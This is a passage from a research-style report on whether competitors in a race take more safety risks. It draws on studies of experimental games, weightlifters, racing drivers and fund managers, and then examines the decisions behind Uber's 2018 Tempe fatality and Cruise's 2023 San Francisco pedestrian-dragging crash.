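The same arithmetic makes the position effect hard to measure. Habitual risk-takers tend to get ahead and then keep taking risks, which can hide any tendency for leaders to take fewer. Including the first-round choice partly accounts for this, which may be why the effect looks larger in that model. Comparisons of robotaxi companies have the same problem, because a company can take the lead by cutting corners on safety, and its record will then make leaders look reckless.

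### Copying a rival's risks

The rival's last move predicted players' choices better than their position did. When players were level and had just played Safe, their odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). That would raise a 50% chance to 65%. The effect was significant in all four main models that included it.

The copying effect is weaker in Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered analysis, which allows each pair its own baseline rate of Unsafe play. The odds of playing Unsafe were only 1.3 times as high after the other player had done so (p = 0.057), and the player's own last move was the better predictor. But adjusting for each pair's baseline may remove some of the real effect, since two players who keep copying each other end up with similar rates.

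To see when copying a rival helps, the researchers compared four simple strategies. One always plays Safe and one always plays Unsafe. The other two copy the rival's last move, but one starts with Safe and the other with Unsafe. If everyone else always plays Safe, a newcomer who starts with Unsafe and then copies the rival will play Unsafe only once and win by half a step at very little risk. Always playing Safe was therefore not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels.

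At the 10% and 60% levels, the equilibrium strategies start with Unsafe. At 90%, the only equilibrium is to start with Safe and then copy the rival. Against a rival who plays Unsafe, a player using this strategy stays half a step behind for the whole race and so never faces a setback. At that level, avoiding a setback is better than winning. If both players follow the strategy, neither ever plays Unsafe. Real players, however, chose Unsafe more than half the time.

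In *No guts, no glory*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) tested the effect of seeing other people's gambles more directly, using contests in which the best strategy was to take no risk. In the most competitive version, fewer than 10% of players followed that strategy in the first rounds, and most of the others took more risk as the game went on. Players took significantly less risk when they could not see what the winners had chosen, and also when there were fewer contestants. The winner of a round in such a contest is often someone who gambled and got lucky, so players who learn from winners will gamble too.

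Copying a rival's shortcut is easy to mistake for a reaction to falling behind, because a rival that has just taken a shortcut has usually gained ground too. The order of events can distinguish the two. If a robotaxi company dropped a precaution soon after a competitor visibly did so, copying would be a plausible explanation whether the company was leading or trailing.

### The middle of the field

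Professional athletes have careers at stake, unlike players competing for £2 in an online game. Weightlifters must also declare how much risk they are taking, by announcing a weight before each of their six attempts. A heavier weight earns a better score if the lift succeeds but makes failure more likely.

*Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) examined the weights that 3,763 weightlifters announced they would attempt at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. It compared each lifter's choices at different points in the same competition, so that differences in ability would not distort the results. Lifters took more risk as they dropped from first place to sixth, then less as they dropped further. Below seventeenth place, they took about as much risk as the leader.

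The effect was largest in sixth place, where a lifter announced about 1.8 kg more than the same lifter would have in first, half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. The difference is between 0.65 and 0.9 kg in simpler estimates, which also peak in the middle ranks. This pattern is close to what Stafford and colleagues' race model implies, which is that competitors gamble when the prize is within reach but not when they are far behind.

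Lifters seem to have been responding to prizes and not just to the discomfort of being behind. Risk rose most between first and second place and between third and fourth, where dropping a place means missing the gold medal or missing a medal altogether. Lifters who were close behind one rival and well ahead of the next also announced 1.2 kg more than those with close rivals on both sides, while lifters who were far behind one rival and just ahead of the next announced 1.2 kg less.

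These effects are modest. Genakos and Pagliero estimate that an extra 1.8 kg lowers the chance of a successful lift by about two percentage points. Rank had a much larger effect in the opposite direction. With the same weight on the bar, a lifter was about ten points more likely to succeed in sixth place than in first. They think this is because leaders perform badly under pressure. Leaders attempted less weight but failed more often, so anyone who measured risk-taking by counting failed lifts would have wrongly concluded that leaders took more risks.

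Studies of racing drivers have to rely on that sort of measure, because they count crashes. *Competitive crowding and risk taking in a tournament* (Bothner, Kang and Stuart, 2007) examined races from 1990 to 2003 in NASCAR, the American stock car series. It counted the competitors close enough in the standings to overtake a driver, and those the driver could realistically overtake. Crashes increased with both numbers, but more with the number of rivals close behind. The effect was strongest when the standings were stable.

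So the drivers in most danger were those about to be caught, whatever their place. Similarly, the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model drops precautions as the gap closes. This is a reason to check how close the next competitor was before attributing a robotaxi leader's caution to its character. But crowded standings could lead to crashes without anyone deciding to take more risk, for example if drivers with similar results tend to be near each other on the track.

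Wood, O'Roark and Demblowski (2012), in *Tournament Chasing NASCAR Style*, found more accidents in NASCAR's end-of-season playoff races. In the races before the playoff, a driver's rank relative to the leader predicted accidents better than the gap in points did. Greve describes research on Formula One by Piezunka and colleagues (2018), in which drivers of similar status were especially likely to collide. The risk was greater when the two were also close in age, when they ranked high and when the season was nearly over.

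Position does not affect risk-taking in every contest. *Leading Effect, Risk Taking and Sabotage in Two Stage Tournaments*, a natural experiment with professional teams, did not support the prediction that those behind take more risk in the final stage because they have "nothing to lose".

### Reckless laggards or cautious leaders

Fund managers resemble companies more than athletes do, since they compete for investors' money over months. Investors favour funds with the best recent returns but are slower to leave the worst ones. A manager with a poor first half of the year may therefore gain a lot from a successful gamble and lose little from a failed one.

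In *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996) compared the volatility of 334 American growth funds, or how much their returns swing, before and after the middle of the year. Funds that were behind at midyear raised their volatility more than funds that were ahead, and the difference grew over time as investors paid more attention to rankings.

In *Compensation Structures in the Mutual Fund Industry*, published in strategy+business, Brown and Starks explained the incentive with a typical bonus scheme. A manager gets a bonus of 100% of salary for finishing in the top quarter, 50% for the next quarter and nothing for finishing below the median. A manager already below the median loses no bonus by dropping to last, although very bad results could mean dismissal. According to Genakos and Pagliero, the economists Chevalier and Ellison also found in 1997 that funds with poor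 midyear results became more volatile.

The result did not hold up well. Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, repeated the test with daily returns, which measure volatility much more precisely than the monthly returns in the original work. The extra risk-taking by laggards disappeared. Busse showed that correlation between one day's return and the next had biased the monthly estimates.

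A much larger study, *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Chen, Hughson and Stoughton, 2024), suggests a different reading of the original result. It used 58,419 annual fund records from 1999 to 2022 and compared the top fifth and the bottom fifth of funds at midyear with the funds in between. Both the leaders and the laggards became more careful than the middle group. In a typical year, the middle group's volatility fell by about two percentage points in the second half, while the leaders' fell by 0.42 points more than that and the laggards' by 0.34 points more.

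Comparing the leaders with the middle group of funds suggests that the leaders were protecting their position. Chen and colleagues support this by showing that funds with bigger leads cut risk more. The leaders' extra reduction also grew toward the end of the year, from 0.42 points for the whole second half to 0.82 points for December alone. A researcher who compared only leaders and laggards might conclude instead that the laggards were gambling, because they took slightly more risk. That difference is only 0.08 points, when average volatility is 20%.

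Their theory predicts this behaviour in leaders. With at least three competitors, everybody should take as much risk as possible until the final stage, when a leader with a big enough lead should play safe. But the theory also predicts that laggards will keep taking maximum risk. In fact, they cut risk more the further behind they were. Chen and colleagues suggest that managers with bad results may be afraid of losing their jobs.

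The robotaxi evidence is ambiguous in the same way. Waymo was more cautious than Uber or Cruise, but that could be because the laggards became reckless, or because the leader slowed down to protect what it had while its rivals behaved as most startups do. Comparing one leader with two laggards can't distinguish between these explanations. It would help to know how each company behaved before its position changed, or how companies in the middle behaved.

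Other researchers still think that lagging funds gamble. Knowledge at Wharton describes work that cites "ample evidence" of this and finds that these funds push up the prices of risky stocks by buying them. *The Who and How of Hedge Fund Risk Shifting*, a working paper from the US Office of Financial Research, found that hedge funds at the bottom at midyear had 0.2% higher volatility in the second half than those at the top. But the best performers raised their risk too, so funds in the middle were the most careful, the reverse of the weightlifters' pattern.

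### When other people bear the loss

A weightlifter who asks for too much weight mainly hurts his own score. Racing drivers can hurt their rivals, but everyone on the track has agreed to race. Fund managers take risks with clients' savings, which Brown and Starks regard as a serious conflict of interest, but those clients chose the fund and can leave it. Unlike the drivers and clients, a pedestrian crossing the road has not chosen to be involved. In the AI-race experiment, a setback harmed only the player who suffered it, which Fernández Domingos and Han list among the study's limitations.

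This matters because the share of the harm a company pays for could affect its decisions more than its place in the race does. Suppose that skipping a round of testing saves a company $10 million and creates a 1% chance of an accident that does $2 billion of harm. If the company had to pay for all the harm, the expected cost would be $20 million and it would do the testing. If it expected to pay for a quarter, the expected cost would be $5 million and it would skip the testing, whether it was leading or trailing. Managers might also refuse to skip testing because they don't want to kill anybody. None of these studies can measure how strong that reluctance is, or whether it weakens when a company falls behind.

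Another difference is that a company far behind can close its programme, as Apple did, whereas a lifter in seventeenth place still has attempts to make and a player who quit the online game forfeited the bonus. The trailing companies that remain may therefore be those most willing to gamble, even if falling behind changed nobody's behaviour.

The contests also had far more data. Genakos and Pagliero used 27,700 attempts to estimate that rank changed the chance of a successful lift by about two percentage points. The robotaxi race has had only a handful of serious American competitors, so comparing their safety records would not reveal an effect of that size.

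## Uber's self-driving unit before the 2018 Tempe death

With so few companies to compare, most of the evidence has to come from individual decisions. Uber's decisions are unusually well documented because a federal investigation followed the death in Tempe.

### How far behind Uber was

Uber was well behind Waymo before the crash. *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* (Wakabayashi, 2018) reported, from 100 pages of company documents, that in March 2018 Uber was struggling to reach a target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona. Waymo's cars had averaged nearly 5,600 miles per disengagement in California in 2017. The figures predate the crash, although the article appeared five days after it.

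The Uber and Waymo figures don't measure the same thing, though at face value Waymo's cars went about 430 times as far without help. Jalopnik's *Uber's Autonomous Test Cars Lagged Behind Competitors Before The Arizona Crash* explains that Uber's 13 miles was an internal goal for Arizona, which required no reports, while Waymo's figure came from a filing to California regulators.

The companies also counted interventions differently. In March 2017, Anand's *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* reported that Uber's cars were averaging 0.67 miles between interventions on one Arizona route and 1.3 miles on another. Uber told her that its count could include routine handovers, such as those near the end of a trip. Waymo had reported 124 disengagements in 636,000 miles for the year to November 2016, or one every 5,100 miles, but left out "many thousands" of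 routine ones. If there were 5,000 of those, Waymo's cars went about 125 miles between handovers of any kind, still roughly a hundred times as far as Uber's cars went a few months later.

Uber did better on serious interventions. On the 1.3-mile route, its cars covered 449 miles in a week without an intervention that Uber classed as critical, such as a driver grabbing the wheel to prevent a likely collision, though a week is a short time. Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, wrote in March 2018 that drivers were still taking control every one to three miles, according to Smart Cities Dive. If his figure and the company's target counted the same kinds of intervention, Uber was far short of the target.

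Axios' *By the numbers* (2019) calls disengagement figures "poor tools" for comparing companies. A better sign of Uber's position is that it was nowhere near testing without safety drivers by March 2018, when Waymo was already doing so in Chandler, another Phoenix suburb.

Uber's managers knew they were behind. Travis Kalanick, the chief executive until 2017, thought Uber's survival depended on self-driving cars, because a rival with no drivers to pay could undercut its fares. It also rankled him that Uber trailed Waymo, according to Levine and Somerville, who covered the trade-secrets trial. In the race models' terms, Uber's enmity was high. It is less clear whether Uber was a close or a distant laggard. Its test results suggest a distant one, but it planned to launch a self-driving service in Arizona by December 2018, according to Morris's *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before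 a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (2018). If its managers believed in that date, they saw Uber as a laggard with a real chance, and Stafford and colleagues' model predicts that such laggards will gamble.

### The crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's automated system was driving through Tempe at about 45 mph. Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her.

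The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and then delayed braking for another second.

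The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and she looked up about a second before the impact. The investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and prevent the crash.

### One safety driver instead of two

Until autumn 2017, two employees rode in each test car. One sat behind the wheel, and the other logged the system's behaviour on a laptop. That September and October, Uber gave both jobs to the person behind the wheel, after installing a tablet that simplified the logging. Morris reports that some employees raised safety concerns about the change.

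Uber gave different explanations for the change. In January 2018 Eric Meyhofer, who ran the self-driving unit, said the cars had improved so much that the driver rarely had to enter data (Claims Journal's *Uber Nearing Self-Driving Cars Without Human Backup Driver* (2018)). After the crash, Uber told the NTSB that the change was an operational decision that let it run more test cars.

The NTSB concluded that having only one person in the car removed a layer of protection and gave the driver more to do, including looking away from the road to use the tablet. One engineer compared it to drivers "watching their cellphone 10 to 15% of the time" in a November 2018 Business Insider article, which drew on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees. A second person would also have made it much harder for the driver to watch television unnoticed.

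This is the clearest case of Uber cutting a corner on safety, because it removed a precaution, over its own employees' concerns, to get more driving out of the same staff. Its test cars drove just over 20,000 miles a week in early March 2017, according to Fortune (2017), and 80,000 a week by the following January, although much of that increase must have come from adding cars.

The evidence linking Uber's switch to one test driver per car with rivalry is indirect. According to the New York Times investigation that Jalopnik summarises, Uber made the switch as it merged two groups of test drivers in preparation for a driverless service. A company trying to catch up has a reason to want such a service soon. But Uber had already made the switch when Waymo announced in November 2017 that it planned to carry passengers without safety drivers, so Uber was not responding to that announcement. No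 one has published a message from the time in which a manager gave a competitor's progress as the reason.

### The limits on emergency braking

Uber's system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a crash would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity, or a very sudden change in braking. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real, unless the driver took over sooner. It did not alert the driver when this delay began. If the hazard was still there after a second, the car braked hard only if that would prevent the crash. If a crash was unavoidable, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, although harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

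In Tempe, the one-second suppression of braking used up nearly all the remaining time. The speeds in the NTSB report imply that the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the system recognised the emergency. At 43 mph, full braking on that road could have stopped the car in about 21 metres if the brakes had taken hold instantly. Real brakes take a moment to work, so hard braking would probably not have prevented the collision, but it would have made it much slower. Removing the one-second wait would not have been enough to allow such hard braking, because Uber also limited how fast the braking could build up. At the permitted rate, it takes 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to the maximum.

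Uber told investigators that it suppressed braking because false alarms might cause the car to make extreme manoeuvres. The NTSB report gives no date for the decision, but Business Insider describes a November 2017 email in which several engineers told colleagues that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve sharply on its own. The engineers wrote that such actions had "real-world risk" if the safety driver did not take over in time and other drivers were not paying attention. A few weeks later they restored more of the car's ability to swerve, but not its ability to brake hard.

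The engineers' safety argument was reasonable. A car that brakes sharply for a shadow can cause a rear-end collision, and several of Business Insider's sources said Uber's software had trouble telling shadows from obstacles, though Uber denied that its cars stopped for shadows. The NTSB counted 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber cars in autonomous mode in the 18 months before Tempe. In 25 of them, another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. Rear-end collisions were therefore a real danger, although false alarms may not have caused any of these.

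But the argument depended on an alert safety driver, and Uber had just removed the second person from the car. The timing was also suspicious, because two days before the engineers' email, the unit's product team had circulated a document asking for no more than one "bad experience" per ride at a large demonstration planned for the end of the year. Anand had reported that March that Uber counted braking too hard as a bad experience. One employee told Business Insider that limiting the car to gentler responses might also make the ride smoother.

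The two-day gap suggests a connection but does not prove one. The engineers may already have been planning the change, and Business Insider quotes no message in which they gave comfort as their reason. On this evidence, they could have been trading one safety risk for another, which is hard to call cutting corners. If they had another motive, it was the demonstration.

### Volvo's own braking system

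The Volvo's factory system, City Safety, could warn the driver and brake automatically for pedestrians and cyclists. Uber disabled it whenever Uber's own system was driving.

Uber and Volvo both gave the NTSB technical reasons for this. The radars in the two systems used the same frequencies, so each was likely to misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them. The NTSB does not say when Uber made the decision.

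Volvo later simulated what City Safety would have done in Tempe, using 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and angle. Automatic braking would have begun 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of the 20, the car avoided her because slowing down gave her time to get out of its path. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

Volvo had an interest in that result, and its computer model assumed the sensors worked perfectly. But when Thatcham Research, a British organisation, re-created the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that Uber's system was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions than the Volvo system it had replaced.

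Uber's technical problem was real but solvable. By December 2018 it had moved its radars to a different frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should take priority. If Uber's engineers knew before the crash that they could do this and decided it would take too long, they cut a corner. Nothing in the NTSB report shows that they considered it, and there is no evidence that a competitor's progress affected the decision.

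### No safety department and few checks on drivers

Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees by March 2018, but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety. The head of operations also managed safety, despite having no background in safety management. The NTSB records no reason for this arrangement. The unit had worked this way since 2015, so no one removed a precaution at a particular moment. The arrangement's effect is also hard to isolate, but investigators thought it led to weak risk assessment and poor supervision of drivers.

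Uber banned drivers from using their phones and put a driver-facing camera in each car. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. They still caught 18 drivers breaking the ban between April 2017 and February 2018, and dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed recordings of the driver in the Tempe crash, who had completed the same route 73 times and received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

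Uber said managers made random spot checks, but it could not document how often. Watching more of the recordings would have cost very little, since the cameras were already in the cars, and would not have delayed the software. In a race model, a company gives up safety to gain speed. Uber gained almost no speed here, so bad management is a better explanation.

Five days before the crash, Miller emailed Meyhofer and six other Uber executives and lawyers to warn that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", as The Information first reported. He wrote that the cars hit something every 15,000 miles, and he urged managers to go back to two people in each car, according to Computing's *Uber manager raised concerns about self-driving vehicle programme*. At 80,000 miles a week, his rate implies about five collisions a week. That is far more than the NTSB's figure of 37 in 18 months,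 so he was probably also counting minor scrapes or cars under manual control.

Miller wrote that after one Uber car drove along a sidewalk, managers essentially ignored the incident until he spoke up, whereas Waymo might have grounded its whole fleet for weeks (Gizmodo). His comparison is useful because he had also worked on Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, though he was leaving Uber for another job when he made it. His superior told him that the team would look into it. Executives had only five days to act before the death, but the problems Miller described had been building up for months.

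### Fear of rivals and fear of cancellation

The most direct evidence that Uber saw itself in a race comes from 2016 texts by Anthony Levandowski, who founded Otto and then led Uber's self-driving work. He told Kalanick that he saw self-driving as a race and that "second place is first loser", and in another text he wrote of the need to "take all the shortcuts we can find" (CBS News). The texts came out in a lawsuit about stolen technology, so he may not have been talking about safety.

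In autumn 2016, Levandowski set his engineers a goal of running cars in San Francisco with nobody behind the wheel by January 2017. Some engineers objected that this was too aggressive, and Uber instead launched a trial with two employees in each car. On the first day, one of the cars ran a red light. Rivalry was affecting Uber's schedule in 2016, but the engineers stopped the company from removing the safety drivers. Levandowski and Kalanick had both lost their positions by the time Uber went from two employees per car to one in autumn 2017.

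Business Insider's sources described pressure to catch up with competitors under the new management as well, but also a more immediate worry that Dara Khosrowshahi, who replaced Kalanick in 2017, would close the self-driving unit. He had considered closing it before deciding that Uber needed it in the long run, according to the New York Times report that Boing Boing (2018) quotes. The unit's leaders wanted to impress him with a ride around April 2018, which employees called "Dara's ride", and the Arizona team hoped to complete it without the safety driver intervening. Senior engineers were earning more than $400,000 a year and directors about $1 million, so they had a lot to lose if the unit closed.

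The fear of Waymo and the fear of cancellation overlap, because trailing Waymo made the unit easier to cancel, but they lead to different decisions. A manager who fears Waymo needs cars that can eventually drive without anyone at the wheel, and hiding their faults doesn't help with that. The limit of one bad experience per ride fits the fear of cancellation much better, since a manager with that fear needs one impressive ride in April. The move to one driver fits both fears, because extra mileage helps engineers improve the software and also looks like progress.

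Khosrowshahi might have considered closing the unit even if Uber had been level with Waymo. The unit was costing $600 million a year, or nearer $1 billion by some accounts, and Uber was losing huge sums. The race models treat each competitor as a single decision-maker, so they cannot represent managers who take risks to protect their own jobs. Managers do not always respond that way, and fund managers with poor results seem to have taken less risk when they feared dismissal. This may be because a fund's losses are visible at once, whereas a weakness in a car's software may not show up in a short demonstration.

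Bonuses may also have mattered. Several of Business Insider's sources said Uber rewarded some employees for reaching milestones quickly, whether or not they had tested carefully. Uber replied that only a few people had received such bonuses and that it had since ended them. But Uber conceded in its safety report that some of its measures of progress, such as how far a car drove without help, had created "perverse incentives".

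Business Insider's account deserves some caution because its sources were anonymous, many of them disliked Meyhofer, and they were speaking after a death for which they had reason to blame somebody else. They also disagreed about the cause. Some thought managers had knowingly put the demonstration ahead of safety, while an engineer who had worked closely with Meyhofer blamed poor communication between teams, which often did not know what the others had switched off. Uber said safety had been its primary concern "every step of the way" (Inverse). The emails and product document are the article's strongest evidence because they date from before the crash.

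Uber therefore meets two of the conditions for a fair test of the claim that trailing companies take more safety risks. Judging by evidence from before the crash, it was behind, and it compromised safety in at least one decision. The evidence that rivalry caused that decision is only circumstantial.

### The official causes and what Uber changed

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated system "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It listed three contributing factors at Uber: "inadequate safety risk assessment procedures", "ineffective oversight of vehicle operators" and a lack of adequate mechanisms for addressing automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It attributed all three to Uber's "inadequate safety culture".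 The other contributing factors were that Herzberg, who was impaired by drugs, crossed outside a crosswalk, and that Arizona's transportation department did not sufficiently oversee testing.

Competitive pressure is not on the list. This is only weak evidence that it played no part, because the investigators studied how Uber managed risk and did not examine its commercial motives.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018, after making changes that the NTSB describes in detail:

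| | At the time of the crash | When testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Checks on attention | Supervisors rarely watched recordings | A camera system alerts the driver and a supervisor if the driver looks away for several seconds |
| Emergency braking | Suppressed for one second; no hard braking just to soften a crash | No suppression; brakes hard even if it can only soften a crash |
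| Volvo's system | Off | On |
| Pedestrians | No allowance for crossing away from a crosswalk | Software expects that some will |
| Safety staff | No separate department | Independent department with an experienced head |
| Top speed | 45 mph | 25 mph, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh |

Uber ran its September 2018 software through a simulation of the crash and found that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the point of impact and missed Herzberg. It also reported that ending the braking suppression had not led to more false alarms, though the company had tested this only at speeds up to 25 mph.

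Uber took much more care after the crash, even though it had lost nine months of road testing to its rivals and was still under pressure to show progress. At a meeting in September 2018, the unit's senior leaders were told, "We need to demonstrate something very publicly by 2019," according to documents that Business Insider saw. Uber's position in the race had, if anything, worsened, so it can't explain the change. A more likely reason is that the company now knew how much a fatal crash would harm it, and that regulators and the press were watching.

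The extra precautions did not help Uber catch up. By September 2020 it had spent about $2.5 billion on a car that could not go more than half a mile without a problem, according to The Information, and many people at the company expected the unit to lose to its rivals. Uber sold the unit to Aurora, another self-driving company, that December. The sale fits Harris and Vickers' model, in which companies that fall behind become discouraged. But Automotive World linked the sale to Uber's search for profitability, and a company short of money might have sold the unit even if it had been leading the race.

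## Cruise and its expansion in San Francisco

Cruise's place in the race is harder to establish than Uber's. It had less experience than Waymo, but it was selling driverless rides in San Francisco fourteen months before Waymo could.

### Ahead on permits, behind on experience

Two state agencies regulate robotaxis in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides which driverless cars may use the roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides which may carry passengers and charge them. In February 2022, the CPUC allowed both Cruise and Waymo to charge for rides with a safety driver in the car (CPUC, 2022). In June, Cruise alone received permission to charge for driverless rides. The CPUC's *Resolution TL-19137* allowed it to use up to 30 cars on selected streets from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., at no more than 30 mph and not in heavy rain or fog.

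Cruise lost this advantage on 10 August 2023, when CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023) let Waymo offer paid driverless rides throughout the city at all hours. CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) approved a larger Cruise service the same day. Even before then, Cruise's lead was narrower than it looked. Both companies could already give free driverless rides at any hour, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023).

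Other measures also put the two companies close together:

| Measure | Cruise | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| First public driverless service | San Francisco, 2022 | Phoenix area, 2020 |
| Paid driverless rides in San Francisco | June 2022 | August 2023 |
| One million driverless miles | February 2023 | January 2023 |
| Total miles, October 2023 | More than 5 million | About 7 million, driverless only |
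| Cars in San Francisco | 70 (end of 2022); 300 at night and 100 by day (August 2023) | 250 (May 2024) |

Cruise's figure for the end of 2022 comes from *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup* (Mathews, 2024), and its August 2023 figures come from California Globe. Waymo's fleet figure is from Meyer. Cruise's total miles come from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) commissioned and released after the crash.

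Waymo's advantage was its preparation. It had driven 20 million miles with safety drivers before starting driverless operation, according to Mathews. It also had by far the lowest disengagement rate in California in 2017.

People at Cruise and GM disagreed about who was ahead, and both views are reasonable because they rest on different measures. In August 2022 Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, told Fortune that Cruise was the first company to deploy such a service in San Francisco. But a former employee told Mathews that people inside Cruise constantly felt GM was watching, and summed up the mood as "We have to get on the road. Waymo is better than us."

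### The push for scale

Cruise co-founder Kyle Vogt became chief executive after Dan Ammann left at the end of 2021. Ammann and Barra had disagreed about when to take Cruise public. Within two months of Ammann's departure, Cruise was putting its cars into service in San Francisco, and some employees argued that the technology was not accurate enough for a large fleet.

The arguments grew worse in 2023. People who worked at Cruise told Mathews that Vogt became "laser-focused on scale" that year. One said Cruise set an internal goal of $150 million in annual revenue by the end of 2023 and that Vogt was making deployment decisions "on the fly at night". Vogt declined to comment. Cruise's public target was $1 billion in revenue by 2025. It was already running limited services in Phoenix, Austin, Houston, Dallas and Miami, and preparing to expand to Nashville, Japan and Dubai.

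Cruise needed a much larger fleet to meet its 2023 target. If the average fare were $20, revenue of $150 million would take about 20,500 rides a day, or 68 for each of Cruise's 300 cars in San Francisco. With 950 cars, the number it recalled that November, each would have needed about 22. The target therefore gave Cruise a strong reason to want daytime service and more cars and cities, regardless of what Waymo did.

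SFMTA (2023) and other San Francisco agencies opposed the expansion in a filing of 31 May, objecting that Cruise's fleet would start at 100 cars and then grow at the company's "sole discretion". In a letter the same day, city officials called driverless cars a technology "not ready for unconstrained commercial deployment", according to Transport Topics. The CPUC postponed its vote twice before approving the expansion.

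Smart Cities Dive reported that complaints about stranded cars and erratic driving began almost as soon as the service opened in summer 2022, and that critics also accused Cruise's cars of getting in the way of emergency vehicles. On 17 August 2023, a week after the CPUC's vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The next day regulators told the company to halve its fleet immediately, according to a news report cited in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024). Less than two months later, Cruise was again discussing expansion with the DMV.

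The cars also depended heavily on people. Staff in Scottsdale, Arizona, watched the fleet around the clock and suggested routes when a car got stuck. Cruise acknowledged in November 2023 that its cars received remote assistance about every four to five miles. This suggests that the cars were less independent than a company planning to expand to several more cities would want, although remote assistance is a precaution, and using it often is not the same as compromising safety.

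### Children, holes and cars that froze

In November 2023, a month after the crash, The Intercept reported on internal Cruise safety documents. According to one, quoted in InsideEVs' *Cruise's Troubles Continue*, its cars "may not exercise additional care around children". In one test, a car detected a child-sized dummy but still hit it at 28 mph, according to The Daily Beast's *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children*. After running simulations, Cruise could not "rule out that a fully autonomous vehicle might have struck the child" (Futurism).

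The cars also had trouble detecting large holes in the road, according to Blue Mountain Eagle's *General Motors’ Cruise defends itself from recent allegations*. The Intercept saw video of a car driving right up to a construction pit with workers inside.

Cruise replied that it had seen the problem with children only in testing and had fixed it. No Cruise car is known to have hit a child. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies self-driving cars, told The Intercept that a memo had warned that Cruise cars could hit more children than an average ride-hailing driver would. He said "the apparent response of management is, keep going."

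According to a safety memo, Cruise ran fewer driverless cars during the day as a precaution to avoid meeting children, and judged that this reduced the risk. The August 2023 figures fit that account, with three times as many cars out at night as during the day, although heavy daytime traffic could also explain the difference. If Cruise planned to drop the limit before fixing the underlying problem, it was planning to cut corners on safety, but the published accounts don't establish which was to come first.

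Former employees disagreed about how ready the cars were. One told Mathews, "These vehicles were not ready. And we would say as much." This person described cars freezing in the middle of junctions and failing to detect objects close to the ground. They also thought Cruise's database showed too many "unwanted public interactions". Another thought Cruise was getting close but had launched "a little bit too early".

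A third person said Cruise had tested the cars thoroughly before the 2022 launch, with billions of miles of simulation, trials on private roads and tens of thousands of miles with safety drivers. The figure for safety drivers probably covers only the final round of testing, since GM's cars had driven 132,000 miles in California in 2017 alone. The same person said that, after the launch, Cruise would reduce or stop the fleet over even small problems.

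### The crash of 2 October 2023

At about 9:30 p.m., a Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light on Market Street. When the light changed, both drove across the intersection. A woman was walking in the crosswalk on the far side against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and paused in front of the Nissan.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, reconstructed what happened next. Its analysis is an appendix to Quinn Emanuel's report.

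| Seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph without braking; the Cruise car is travelling at 17.6 mph in the next lane |
| 1.2 before | She comes off the Nissan after tumbling over its hood and roof |
| 0.8 before | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| 0.25 before | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer right |
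| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.2 after | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.8 after | It stops for less than a tenth of a second, then moves off again |
| 5.8 after | Its software notices a mismatch in how the wheels are turning and orders an immediate stop |
| 8.8 after | It stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too. To avoid her completely, the Cruise car would have had to start braking at almost the moment she landed in its lane. The software had been tracking the woman and the Nissan, and its predicted paths for them were consistent with a collision. But its planning of the car's own path did not account for the possible effects of such a collision.

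Exponent said that an attentive human would not have driven on after the impact. The Cruise car drove on because of a chain of errors. Just before the impact, its laser sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, so the software misjudged her position and classified the impact as a side collision. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but to pull over to the outermost lane after a side collision. It was already in that lane, but because of a labelling error in its map, the software did not treat its position as a suitable place to stop.

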